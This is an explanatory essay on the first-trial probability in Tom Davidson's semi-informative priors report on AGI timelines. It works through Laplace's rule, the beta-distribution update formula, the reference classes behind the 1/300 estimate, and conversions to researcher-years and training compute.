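# The first-trial probability in Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors on AGI timelines

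## What the first-trial probability is and how it produces a forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, software that can do the whole range of human mental work. Most forecasts of its arrival start from the technology, such as what current systems can do, how fast they improve, and how much computing power a system as able as a human brain might need. A forecaster can also leave this out and start from how many years researchers have tried to build AGI without success and how long other hard research goals have taken. Such a forecast depends mostly on the first-trial probability, which is the chance, judged before anyone has begun, that the first unit of serious effort (a year of research, say) produces AGI.

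The first-trial probability is the central input of Tom Davidson's long report *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, published on 25 March 2021. Davidson was then at Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, whose work includes reducing the risks from advanced AI. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had already drafted a forecast based on the computing power needed to train a very powerful system. Davidson wanted a different kind of estimate that ignored what AI research had achieved. The report defines AGI as a program, or a collection of programs, that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as a human can and for no more money.

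Davidson asks you to imagine going into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which is usually taken as the start of AI as a field. Once a year you learn only how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether AGI exists yet. When you come out in 2021, how likely should you think AGI is to arrive by a given year?

The forecast is a prior, a probability held before looking at the detailed evidence and open to revision afterwards. Davidson mostly asks about the end of 2036 because he wanted a figure to compare with one Holden Karnofsky gave in 2016. Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, had put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at more than 10%. The report's 2036 probabilities all assume that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2020.

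### Laplace's rule of succession

Davidson begins with a much older formula, Laplace's rule of succession. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, describe it as the oldest Bayesian account of this kind of induction after Bayes's own. A Bayesian method starts from a probability and revises it as evidence comes in. Laplace illustrated the rule by asking how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know about the universe is that the sun has risen every day so far.

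Laplace assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance p of rising each day, and began by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After k sunrises in a row, the probability of another is then (k + 1)/(k + 2), or 4/5 after three. An easy way to remember this is to add one imaginary sunrise and one imaginary failure to the real observations, then take the fraction of days on which the sun rose. Without the imaginary observations, that fraction would be 100% after only three sunrises, which is far too sure.

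For AGI, the 64 years of trying from 1956 to the end of 2020 all count as failures. Adding the two imaginary observations gives one success in 66 observations, so the chance of success in the next year is 1/66. The chance of failing every year from 2021 to 2036 is the product of the sixteen yearly chances of failure, 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. The chance of AGI by 2036 under this rule is therefore about 20%.

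Davidson thinks this is too high, mainly because of where the rule starts. Before the 64 real failures, the rule has only its imaginary observations, one success and one failure. So in 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. People could have known then that these probabilities were too high, because very ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. The starting probability still affects the forecast after 64 failures, so lowering it also lowers the figure for 2036.

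The other complaint is that the forecast depends on how long a trial lasts, which the rule doesn't specify. The first trial always gets a 50% chance of success, whatever its length. The chance of AGI in the first ten years is therefore 83% with two-year trials, 91% with one-year trials and 99% with one-month trials, although the assumptions about AI research are the same. Others, including Sevilla and Erdil (2022) in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, have tried to fix the rule itself.

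The forecaster Nuño Sempere defended the rule against these criticisms in the comments under Davidson's forum post *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021). Sempere pointed out that the Dartmouth organisers were wildly optimistic, hoping for significant advances from ten people in two months, and that the choice of time unit stops mattering after a while. The point about units is right. Monthly trials put the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 at 192/961, which is still 20%. Davidson agreed, but observed that the unit stops mattering only after so long that the rule would have given a high probability to AGI having already arrived. Davidson also allowed that the Dartmouth optimism was some reason for a higher starting value, though not one as high as 50%. The average wait was more than 50 years even in a list of the best examples of quick and dramatic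 technical progress, which left out the projects that failed.

Davidson's reply also contained an argument that seems more damaging to the rule than either complaint in the report. If someone initially gives 20% to AGI being impossible and 80% to Laplace's rule, 64 years of failure count heavily against the rule, because it made early success nearly certain. The weight on impossibility rises above 90%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 1.6%. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 instead of the rule's 50%, failure is much less surprising, so the weight on impossibility rises only to 29% and the chance by 2036 is 6.3%. Anyone who starts with a modest doubt that AGI is possible therefore cannot keep the rule's 20% forecast for 2036, and gets a higher forecast by starting from a lower first-trial probability.

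### The four inputs

Davidson's remedy keeps Laplace's method and lets the user choose the settings. There are four of them, and a complete choice fixes a forecast.

| Input | What it sets | Laplace's rule | Davidson's central case, counting in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | The chance that the first trial succeeds | 1/2 | 1/300 |
| Virtual successes | How slowly the estimate falls as trials fail | 1 | 1 |
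| Regime start-time | The date from which failures count | 1956 | 1956 |
| Trial definition | What counts as one try | A calendar year | A calendar year |

Only the top row differs. Davidson took 1/300 from the record of comparable research goals, as a central value in a wide range.

The first two inputs together describe what you believe about p, the unknown chance of success per trial, before any trials. Davidson expresses that belief as a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that is higher where p is more likely to lie. Two numbers determine its shape, a count of virtual successes and a count of virtual failures, which work like the imaginary observations in the sunrise problem. Laplace's flat curve has one of each. The first-trial probability is the share of virtual observations that are successes. If it is 1/300 and there is one virtual success, there are 299 virtual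 failures, so the curve is concentrated near zero. To update on a real failure, you add one to the count of failures.

That gives the update formula. Write the first-trial probability as 1/N and the number of virtual successes as v. After n failed trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is

E(p) = 1/(N + n/v).

(The report's main text prints this without the division sign, but a footnote prints it correctly.) The denominator is the sum of N, which represents how hard AGI looked beforehand, and n/v, which represents how much harder the failures have made it look. Early on, N is much larger than n/v. After a very long run of failures, n/v is much larger than N, and the choice of N makes little difference.

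In the formula, a larger v means that each failure lowers the estimate less. If the estimate starts at 1/100, it takes 100 failures to halve it to 1/200 with v = 1, and 50 with v = 0.5. With v = 10, an example worked out in Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), 100 failures lower it only to 1/110. Extreme values of v give implausible results. With v = 0.1, 50 failures would cut the estimate from 1/100 to 1/600, which is too large a drop for such an unsurprising delay. As v approaches infinity, failures stop affecting the estimate, so it would stay at 1/100 even after 10,000 years of unsuccessful work. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1.

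The start-time is the date before which the absence of AGI is little evidence of how hard it is to build, because nobody was seriously trying. The trial definition converts the period since then into a number of failed trials, and the period ahead into a number of further trials. A trial can be a stretch of time or a given percentage increase in research effort or computing power, and this choice changes the forecast a good deal.

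A first-trial probability is meaningful only if the trial is defined, and choosing the two together keeps the forecast from depending on the unit of time. Suppose you judge that the first twenty years of effort had a 10% chance of success. With v = 1, the first-trial probability must then be 1/181 for yearly trials or 1/2161 for monthly trials, and both give 6.2% for 2021 to 2036. Laplace's rule instead fixes the first-trial probability at 50% for any unit, so the other probabilities change with the unit.

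The first-trial probability also has to be a judgment from before the trials. Sempere suspected that people call AGI highly ambitious because decades of work have failed to produce it. If so, Davidson would be counting those failures twice, once when he lowers the starting value because AGI is ambitious and again when he updates on the failed trials. Davidson answered that the label would have fitted in 1956, since AGI would allow the automation of nearly all labour, but conceded that knowledge of the failures might have influenced his range. If it did, the range is too low. There is no clean way to rule this out, because everyone who sets the number today knows that the first decades of work didn't produce AGI.

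### A forecast worked through

Take Davidson's central case: N = 300, v = 1, yearly trials from 1956. At the end of 2020 there have been 64 failures, so the chance of success in 2021 is 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. If 2021 fails, the chance for 2022 is 1/365, and so on. The chance that all sixteen years to 2036 fail is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379.

The chance that at least one succeeds is what remains, 16/379, or 4.2%. The same cancelling works for any numbers as long as v = 1. The chance of success in the next m trials, after n failures, is

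m/(N + n + m − 1).

Put in N = 2 and the result is Laplace's 16/81 again.

Under Laplace's rule, 64 years without AGI cut the yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/66, a factor of 33. For a forecaster who started at 1/300, the same 64 years cut it to 1/364, a drop of less than a fifth. The 4.2% forecast is therefore low almost entirely because the starting probability was low. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036, and that within this framework a probability much below 5% requires having expected, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

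With v = 1, a first-trial probability of 1/N implies a median wait of N − 1 trials, because the formula gives exactly one half when n is zero and m is N − 1. A first-trial probability of 1/300 therefore means that, as seen from 1956, AGI was as likely as not to take more than 299 years. Many people will find this easier to judge than a chance per year. The 4.2% is a different quantity from the first-trial probability, though Epoch AI confuses the two when it gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%. His best guess is 1/300, or a third of one percent.

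These figures date from 2021. If there is no AGI by the end of 2026, the count of failures rises to 70 and ten years remain before the end of 2036. By our calculation, not Davidson's, the chance of AGI in those ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%. The denominator stays the same because each passing year moves one trial from the future to the past, leaving the total at 80. The forecast for a fixed date therefore falls in proportion to the years left, while the yearly chance barely changes, from 1/364 to 1/370. Davidson's full estimate, which includes other ways of counting trials, is about 8%, and it also falls roughly in proportion to the years left. Davidson told Sempere that it would drop to about 4% if one ruled out AGI to the end of 2028.

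A drop from 4.2% to 2.6% thus comes only from adding six more years without AGI to the calculation. It doesn't mean that AGI has become harder or more distant. The framework deliberately leaves out evidence such as what AI systems learned to do in those years, and anyone who wants a considered view has to add it afterwards.

### Rice's objection

Issa Rice is not persuaded by an objection to Laplace's rule that uses buildings as an example, discussed in *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines* on Rice's public wiki, Issawiki. Rice agrees that we should estimate how long a building will stay up using what we know about all the other buildings. But if we had never seen a building before, Laplace's reasoning would be "wrong but still reasonable", since every other method would also get it wrong with so little to go on. On this view, the example shows only that it is foolish to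 ignore evidence you have, not that the rule is a bad one for somebody who has none.

This criticism is fair as a point about the rule in general, and Davidson comes close to accepting it in a later post, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*. His example is the Gherkin, a London tower finished in 2003. After 19 years without a collapse, the rule gives a 1/21 chance that the tower falls down next year. That is absurd, and Davidson's explanation is that the rule leaves out what we already knew when the tower opened. He still accepts the rule where survival so far is the main evidence, as it may be for how long Christianity will last. So there is no disagreement about buildings, but there could still be one about whether AGI is like the Gherkin, which we knew a lot about from the start, or like the first building anyone ever saw, where the main evidence would be how long it had stood.

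The objection fails for AGI. Although nobody had seen an AGI built by 1956, people had seen many attempts at difficult scientific and technical goals, and they knew that such attempts seldom succeed within a year. That is little evidence compared with what we know about office towers, but it is easily enough to rule out 50%. The rule also fails under complete ignorance. Someone who had never seen a building would have to give it a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year or in its first day, depending on the unit of time, and Rice's defence offers no way to choose the unit. The objection does have some force against any particular replacement for 50%. The less the comparison cases resemble AGI, the less reason there is to trust 1/300 over 1/100 or 1/1000, and Davidson describes the arguments from those cases as fairly weak.

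## How to estimate the value from comparable research goals

AGI research has had only one first year, so nobody can directly measure how often a first year succeeds. Davidson instead infers a first-trial probability for AGI from how long other research goals and technologies took. He lists several reference classes, which are groups of cases that resemble AGI in some way that might bear on how hard it is to build. He then uses data and intuition to estimate or bound the probability from each class. Finally, he weights the results by how relevant each class seems, which a forecaster can do with a formula or by intuition.

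Davidson illustrates this with made-up numbers. If people solve a quarter of hard computer science problems within 20 years of effort, that suggests a first-trial probability of about 1/60. If technologies that automate as much work as AGI would arrive less than once a century, the probability should be below 1/100. If scientific fields have more than a 5% chance of reaching an ambitious milestone within 50 years, it should be above roughly 1/1000. Someone who thinks AGI is more like a large collection of computer science problems than a single one might then lower the 1/60 estimate to a value between 1/1000 and 1/100.

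### From a track record to a first-trial probability

A track record usually gives a chance of success over some period, while the framework needs a chance for the first year. With one virtual success, and before any failures, the chance of success within n years is n/(N + n − 1). If you call that chance q and solve for N, you get

N = n(1 − q)/q + 1.

A 25% chance of success within 100 years gives N = 100 × 0.75/0.25 + 1 = 301, so the first-trial probability is about 1/300. A 50% chance within 50 years gives N = 51, or about 1/50. With half a virtual success, the same chances of success imply a somewhat higher first-trial probability, because each failure then lowers the estimate by more.

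A trial here means a year of sustained research. If researchers gave up on AGI for a decade, those ten years would not count.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; estimates of 1/300 (conservative) and 1/50 (optimistic) | Most informative |
| High-impact technology that a field was trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 (conservative) or 1/300 (aggressive) | Weakly informative |
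| Technology that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjecture | About 1/170 | Least informative |

Davidson chose these four classes because he could derive a number from them, and he doesn't claim that they are the ones most like AGI. He thinks a reasonable person's figures could differ from his by a factor of three in either direction, perhaps more.

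### Ambitious goals of serious scientific fields

By "feasible" Davidson means that a large share of experts think the technology is possible eventually, and a fair number think it is possible within a few decades. AGI met both conditions in the expert surveys available to him. As evidence of how such efforts turn out, he lists successes in a supplement, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*. Physicists did not know about the electron in 1895, and by 1970 they had the standard model, which covers every fundamental force except gravity. In 1789 leading chemists doubted Lavoisier's account of the elements, and by 1871 chemistry had Mendeleev's periodic table. The atomic bomb came much faster. Nobody knew of the strong nuclear force in 1930, and the bomb existed by 1945. Steam power took the longest, with 148 years between the first commercial engine and the time when steam engines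 generated 80% of power in the United States.

Davidson counts eleven comparable research goals, with a median time of 75 years and a mean of 78. If AGI were like them, the first-trial probability would be between 1/100 and 1/50. Davidson takes 1/50 as an optimistic estimate, for someone who thinks AGI resembles the quicker cases.

Some of the end points are odd, though. The entry on computing runs from the first general-purpose digital computer in 1945 to three billion internet users in 2015, and the one on solar power ends in 2017, when panels supplied 2.6% of the world's electricity. Researchers in 1945 weren't trying to get three billion people online, and a different cut-off could change either period by decades. The list is good evidence that science can achieve a great deal in a century, but estimating from this class requires evidence that researchers reach the goals their fields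 set, and the list is weaker evidence of that. Davidson calls the list an intuition pump, and one of his reasons for a lower estimate is that goals set in advance may succeed less often than open-ended exploration.

Davidson has other reasons for going lower. AGI may be unusually ambitious even compared with the goals on the list. It may also come as thousands of specialised systems, in which case covering every human task might well take more than a century. But his main reason is that he picked the examples because they succeeded, and left out the many research efforts that failed. He cuts the conservative estimate by a factor of three to correct for this. That cut alone takes 1/100 to his final figure of 1/300, so unless he started from something higher than 1/100, the final figure doesn't account for the other reasons.

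Davidson gives two arguments that the selection problem is smaller than it looks. First, researchers would not keep working on a hopeless idea for long, so an idea that receives many years of sustained effort is probably promising. Second, experts regard AGI as feasible, which makes it more like the successes than a random ambitious project would be. The first argument seems weak, because people tried for centuries to turn lead into gold. Expert opinion is better evidence, but the surveys date from long after 1956, when AI was a new branch of computer science that could have turned out to be a fad.

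We can judge whether a factor of three is about right by asking what share of ambitious fields would have to succeed. Suppose, for simplicity, that a field either succeeds on the timescale of the list or never does. Half of the successes then come within 75 years. A first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 20% chance of success in 75 years, which implies that about 40% of such fields eventually succeed. For 1/1000, the share is about 14%. These are our calculations. Checking them would require success rates for fields with ambitious goals, which Davidson didn't have but writes that he would ideally have collected.

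The lower limit needs less evidence. Davidson argues that it would be overconfident to give a serious field less than a 3% chance of reaching one of its central aims in 100 years, or less than 1% in 30 years. Either percentage converts to a first-trial probability of about 1/3000. Nobody had made a systematic attempt at AGI before 1956, and the human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, though not that a machine can have it. In the supplement, Davidson adds that the first-trial probability should probably be above 1/1000, which means a 9% chance in 100 years. Choosing between these limits requires judging whether 3% or 9% is the lowest reasonable estimate for 100 years, and few people have intuitions precise enough to do that.

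### Whether the method predicts too much

If a serious field's efforts are enough to give AGI a decent chance, the same should hold for other technologies that serious fields are trying to build. As a check, Davidson supposes that scientists in 2020 were working on ten technologies with a very large impact, and that we should expect fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in a ten-year period. This gives an upper limit of 1/100 on the first-trial probability. If we should expect fewer than 0.25, the limit is 1/300.

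By the simplest calculation, ten technologies with a 1/100 chance each year produce one expected success in ten years, twice as many as he allows. This calculation seems to leave out past effort, which matters because the yearly chance falls as the years without success add up. After n years without success, the expected number of successes from ten technologies over the next ten years is 100/(N + n + 9). When n is 91, this comes to 0.5 for N = 100 and 0.25 for N = 300. Both limits therefore fit if people had been working on each technology for about ninety years by 2020.

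Davidson does not state any such assumption in his summary of the argument, but the conservative limit depends on it. The limit would be 1/127 if the ten fields had been trying for 64 years, as AI had, and 1/191 if they had all just started.

The limit depends even more on how impressive a technology must be to count as high-impact. Davidson calls these ten technologies "transformative", but half a technology per decade is five per century. Elsewhere he assumes that only two technological developments in history have transformed work and society, and puts the chance of another at no more than 1/130 a year, or about 0.08 per decade. If the ten technologies had to meet that standard, the conservative limit would drop from 1/100 to about 1/1200, assuming the same ninety years of past effort. Davidson himself places very little weight on the precise numbers. He also admits in an appendix that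 he has no good argument that values below 1/100 lead to implausible predictions, which leaves little support for the aggressive limit of 1/300.

A sceptic might press the same worry with sillier examples. Does the framework also give a real chance, every year, to the Messiah coming or to somebody finding the philosopher's stone? Davidson replies that a forecaster would choose different inputs for such events:

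- No serious scientific field is working towards them, so the first-trial probability should be much lower.
- People have searched for the elixir of life for a very long time, so there are many more failures to count.
- Most experts think AGI is feasible, while a forecaster should give much more initial weight to the philosopher's stone being impossible.
- The number of AI researchers and the computing power they use were growing quickly, whereas the resources behind many of the crazy projects have shrunk.

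He adds that some events would come with clear warning signs. We can rule out a large Mars colony in the next few years because nobody has begun to build one, so it makes more sense to forecast when the first signs will appear.

If we give alchemy the same first-trial probability as AGI, 1/300, but count 2,000 years of failure, its chance of success over the next sixteen years is 16/2315, or 0.7%, compared with 4.2% for AGI from 2021 to 2036. If the forecaster also began with even odds that alchemy is impossible, the chance falls to about 0.08%, even without lowering the first-trial probability.

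The reply is convincing for old and discredited projects, but less so for respectable ones, such as stopping human ageing or reading minds with a machine, where serious work is recent and few experts would call the goal impossible. For these, the main safeguard is the limit on how many such technologies we should expect, and that limit is very loose.

### Technologies that changed work and society

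Some people doubt that AGI is realistic because its effects would be so large. Davidson quantifies this doubt by arguing that the chance of AGI arriving in a given year must be lower than the chance of any transformative technology arriving, and that there have been very few such technologies in history.

Davidson assumes that two such events have occurred in the ten thousand years or so since farming began. He also assumes that the chance of one in any year is proportional to the technological progress made that year. Modern years see far more progress than ancient ones, so he gives them a higher probability, with an upper limit of 1/130 a year. Spreading the two events evenly over the whole period would give 1/5000 a year.

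Two events are little evidence for estimating a rate. Counting one instead of two would lower the limit from 1/130 to roughly 1/260, and counting three would raise it to about 1/87. Davidson accepts that perhaps no past development has had an impact comparable to AGI's, which would leave the class empty. He still finds the class somewhat informative because he believes a technology's impact is related to how hard it is to develop. Even if 1/130 is right, it is only an upper limit. How far below it AGI's probability should be depends on how many other technologies might transform society first, and Davidson doesn't estimate that number.

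### Mathematical conjectures

The best data are on mathematical conjectures, the class that looks least like AGI. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, investigated how long notable conjectures take to resolve, without deliberately choosing difficult ones. It found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. At that constant rate, mathematicians would settle half of all conjectures within about 118 years. Unlike the list of scientific successes, this rate accounts for problems that remain open.

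The 1/170 figure isn't quite a first-trial probability, because it averages over conjectures of different ages, some of which have remained unresolved after many years of work. In Davidson's framework, a long run of failures lowers the yearly chance of success, so the figure for a new conjecture should be somewhat higher. This correction is small compared with the doubt about relevance. A conjecture is one precisely stated problem, and Davidson doubts that resolving one is similar to developing AGI.

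The rate also comes from a period when people did nearly all of the mathematics. In July 2026 an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939 (Fortune, 2026). On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more mathematical advances by an unreleased model named Astra, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. Many mathematicians see such results as a phase transition in what AI can do in their subject (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Data collected today would probably show a higher rate. But that rate would partly measure AI progress, so it would be a mistake to use it for a number meant to reflect how hard AGI looked in 1956.

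### Settling on 1/300

Davidson did not find it useful to combine the classes with a formula. He favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and prefers the higher end. If he had to pick a number, he says, it would be about 1/300, "perhaps higher". He thinks values below 1/3000 or above 1/50 would be difficult to justify.

The top of the range matches the conservative limit from the technologies of 2020. Values much higher than 1/100 also share a drawback of Laplace's rule, since they make the failures since 1956 strong evidence that AGI is impossible. The bottom of the range matches the level that Davidson thinks a serious field should probably exceed. The central value equals his conservative estimate for ambitious scientific goals and is about a factor of three from either end.

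Davidson hopes that several weak arguments can together support a range that none of them could support alone. The approach works reasonably well for the top of the range, because the technologies of 2020, the transformative technologies and the conjectures all suggest values of around 1/100 or less. The bottom of the range depends almost entirely on the track record of ambitious fields, because the classes that give only upper limits can't rule out very small values and Davidson gives the conjectures little weight. Someone who thinks that ambitious fields mostly fail could therefore choose a value well below 1/1000 without contradicting much of the other evidence.

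Davidson's first-trial probability of 1/300, with yearly trials, gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Epoch AI mistakenly reports that 4% as the first-trial probability itself. A first-trial probability of 4%, or 1/25, would be twice the highest estimate from any of the reference classes and would have implied a 50% chance of AGI by 1980.

Reviewers suggested other reference classes to Davidson, including hard business problems and very hard ancient ambitions. Their examples of ancient ambitions were immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. Davidson wasn't sure what first-trial probabilities these classes would suggest, but the ancient ambitions allow a rough estimate. Of the six, only flying to the moon has been achieved. Over 2,000 years of trying, one success in six converts to a first-trial probability of about 1/10,000,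 well below the bottom of Davidson's range. If only the last 200 years count as serious effort, it converts to about 1/1000, which is the bottom of his range. The examples are too few and too arbitrary to settle the value, but the estimate can depend as much on when serious effort began as on the choice of class.

The classes are also too vague to reflect small changes in the goal. "Ambitious", "serious" and "high impact" have no sharp boundaries, so a forecaster might give much the same answers for AGI and for something a little easier or harder. Davidson thinks the method can reflect large changes. For an AI that plays chess like a grandmaster, the class of transformative technologies would be irrelevant, and for superintelligent AI, the record of ambitious but feasible projects would be less relevant than it is for AGI. He concedes that even these adjustments are highly subjective and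 that minor changes might make no difference. Dropping the requirement that AGI cost no more than a human would make it easier to achieve, but a forecaster couldn't tell from the four classes whether to raise 1/300 to 1/290 or 1/200.

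## How the value changes when trials are counted in researchers or computing power

The 1/300 estimate gives each year without AGI equal weight, although perhaps ten people worked on AI in 1956 and about 22,400 published research on it in 2019. Counting trials in years also ignores any future growth in effort.

Davidson repeats the forecast with two other kinds of trial. One is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. The other is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), that anyone has used to develop a single AI system. The central estimate for AGI by 2036 rises from 4% with calendar years to about 8% with researcher-years and 15% with compute.

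### Why a trial is a percentage increase

Treating a single researcher-year as a trial gives strange results in a growing field, though it might seem the more natural unit. If the amount of research grows by 11% a year, the total doubles about every seven years, so the next seven years contain as many researcher-years as the field's whole history. Once the number of failures is much larger than N, the formula m/(N + n + m − 1) gives a chance of about one half that AGI arrives within the next seven years, and it would still do so after a thousand years of failure.

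Percentage increases avoid this. A field that grows at a steady rate completes the same number of trials every year, as with calendar years, and a faster-growing field completes more of them. Davidson bases the choice on a model of research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. Earlier discoveries make researchers more productive if the exponent φ is positive, but make further progress harder if it is negative, perhaps because the easy ideas have already been found.

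The model needs two assumptions before it yields a trial definition:

- φ is less than 1. Otherwise a growing workforce would make technology improve at an ever faster percentage rate. In the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially, while the rate of improvement stayed roughly constant.
- Each 1% increase in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

Adding up the research over time gives A = k × R^m, where R is the total researcher-years so far, k is a constant and m = 1/(1 − φ). A 1% increase in R always raises A by the same percentage. If φ is 0.5, for example, m is 2 and A rises by 2.01%. Each 1% increase in total research therefore has the same chance of producing AGI. For compute, the largest training run so far takes the place of R.

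The assumption about φ has good evidence behind it, but the equal-chances assumption is a judgment. It suits someone who doesn't know how much research AGI needs even to within a few powers of ten. It also leaves a very long tail, because each 1% increase in total research takes longer once a field stops growing. If AI research grows by 12.9% a year until 2100 and then levels off, Davidson calculates a 28% chance that AGI would take more than 1.2 million years. That hardly affects a forecast for 2036, but it is a reason to be careful about using these trials for the distant future.

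### Converting to researcher-years

The fields used to estimate 1/300 were presumably growing too. Davidson reasons that if AI research had grown at a normal rate for such fields, switching units shouldn't change the forecast. He takes the normal rate to be 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of researchers in the United States from 1930 to 2014.

A year of 4.3% growth contains about 4.2 increases of 1%, so 1/300 per year becomes roughly 1/1,270 per trial. AI research grew faster, by about 11% a year, which gives 10.5 trials a year, or 2.48 times the normal number. The arithmetic is simplest if we keep N at 300 and convert AI's history into normal years. The 64 years to the end of 2020 then count as 158.6, and the sixteen years to 2036 count as 39.7. The chance of AGI by 2036 is

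39.7/(300 + 158.6 + 39.7 − 1) = 39.7/497.3, or 8.0%.

Although there are 2.48 times as many future trials, the forecast doesn't quite double because the number of past failures is multiplied by the same factor. At any steady growth rate, the forecast stays below 16/80, or 20%, which is also roughly the forecast from Laplace's rule.

Both growth rates are uncertain. The 11% comes from the AI Index 2019, which found that peer-reviewed AI papers had increased by 11.4% a year over two decades. Other sources in the report suggest anything from 3% to 21%, which would put the forecast between 3.2% and 11%. The normal rate could be higher as well. The fastest-growing individual fields in the American data grew by 8.6% a year, and using that figure reduces the forecast to 5.1%. (The appendix table with these results is mislabelled 4.3%.)

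Davidson notes that the normal growth rate would ideally be the average for the research efforts used to choose 1/300. The 4.3% figure is instead the growth rate of American research as a whole since 1930, which may be slower than that of a typical young field. Several of the original efforts, including the periodic table and steam power, ended long before 1930. The rise from 4% to 8% therefore depends on a comparison with fields that only partly match the ones behind 1/300. Someone who already expected AI to grow quickly when choosing 1/300 shouldn't make the adjustment, because it would count the same growth twice.

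### Converting to compute

To convert the probability from research to compute, Davidson assumes that one doubling of total research contributes as much to progress as X doublings of the compute used in the largest training run. At his preferred value of X = 5, a 1% increase in compute has about a 1/6,300 chance of producing AGI, a fifth of the chance for a 1% increase in research.

It is easier to follow the calculation in powers of ten. A first-trial probability of 1/300 gives even odds of AGI within 299 normal years, during which total research would grow by about 5.5 powers of ten. With X = 5, that is worth 27.3 powers of ten of compute. The chance of AGI is then

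D/(27.3 + P + D),

where P is the number of powers of ten already tried without success and D is the number still to be added by 2036. This is our restatement, and it reproduces the published results.

Counting starts from the compute that one dollar bought in 1956. By 2020 the price of compute had fallen by 11 powers of ten, and the largest training run, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million, so P is about 17.7. Starting from $10 or $100 instead would add only a percentage point or two to the forecast.

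Davidson assumes that compute becomes another hundred times cheaper by 2036. In his conservative case, the largest run costs $100 million by then, so D is 3.3 and the chance of AGI is about 7%. In his aggressive case, it costs $100 billion, so D is 6.3 and the chance is 12% to 13%, depending on rounding. The heading of Davidson's table for the aggressive case mistakenly gives the cost as "$100 million".

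The value of X comes from an OpenAI analysis of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 doublings. If research grew by 11% a year, total research roughly doubled in that time, so one doubling of research had the same effect as about 5.5 doublings of compute.

This is weak evidence for such an important input because it covers only one task. Davidson points out that it may also make X too low, because researchers contribute in other ways, such as inventing new architectures. X also depends on how fast research was growing. Attendance at the largest AI conferences rose by 21% a year over much the same period. If total research grew that fast, it doubled almost twice and X is about 3. If it grew by 3% a year, X is about 18. By our calculation, the aggressive forecast is 16% in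 the first case and 5% in the second.

In an economic model where progress depends on research and compute as R^α × C^β, X is α/β, but a footnote in Davidson's report gives it as β/α. Using a constant X also means assuming that the exchange rate between research and compute doesn't depend on the amount of either.

Any doubt about the starting value of 1/300 per year also applies to the converted figures. With X = 5, a starting value of 1/1000 gives 3% to 5.5%, and 1/100 gives 11% to 20%. The starting value matters much less with X = 1, where even 1/3000 gives 4.4% to 8.1%, compared with 0.5% when trials are counted in years.

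### Anchors from biology

The other way to set a first-trial probability for compute doesn't use 1/300. It starts from how much computation nature needed to produce intelligence. Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague of Davidson's, estimated that matching the human brain might take 10^15 FLOP per second. Ajeya Cotra put the computation in all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution at 10^41 FLOP. These figures lead to three models:

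- The lifetime anchor gives even odds of AGI by the time the largest training run reaches 10^24 FLOP, roughly what a brain performs in its first 30 years. Failures count from 1956.
- The evolutionary anchor gives even odds by 10^41 FLOP. It gives no chance below 10^21, the compute needed to run a brain-sized system for two weeks while engineers debug it.
- The log-uniform model spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the twenty powers of ten between 10^21 and 10^41, and leaves 20% for anything beyond.

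In the log-uniform model, each power of ten of computing power starts with a 4% chance of being where AGI arrives. GPT-3 had already passed almost three of them, so the chance for each of the rest rises to about 4.5%. Another 3.3 powers of ten then give a 15% chance of AGI. This model doesn't use the beta distribution, which handles upper limits badly. If you were 90% sure that AGI needs between 10^20 and 10^40 FLOP, a beta distribution would put more than half of the probability below 10^23.

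| Model | Largest run costs $100 million by 2036 | Largest run costs $100 billion by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from 1/300, with X = 5 | 7% | 13% |
| Lifetime anchor | 8.9% | 16% |
| Evolutionary anchor | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform | 15% | 29% |
| Equal weights | 11% | 20% |

Giving the two spending cases equal weight as well produces the 15% estimate.

The evolutionary anchor gives a higher chance of AGI than the lifetime anchor, although it assumes that AGI needs far more compute. This is because the largest training run passed 10^21 FLOP only recently, so there are few failures to count under the evolutionary anchor. The lifetime anchor had already given AGI about a 50% chance by 2020, and its later forecasts are much lower because AGI wasn't developed by then.

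The framework was meant to exclude estimates of the compute AGI needs and comparisons between AI systems and brains, but three of the four models here rely on them. Without those three, the central compute estimate is about 10%. Davidson acknowledges that the anchors depart from the spirit of the report and says he doesn't literally believe any of the hypotheses. He includes them because their results are similar to the converted figure, which he thinks makes the findings more robust. However, all four models use the same forecast of compute growth, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

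### How the 2021 forecasts of compute have held up

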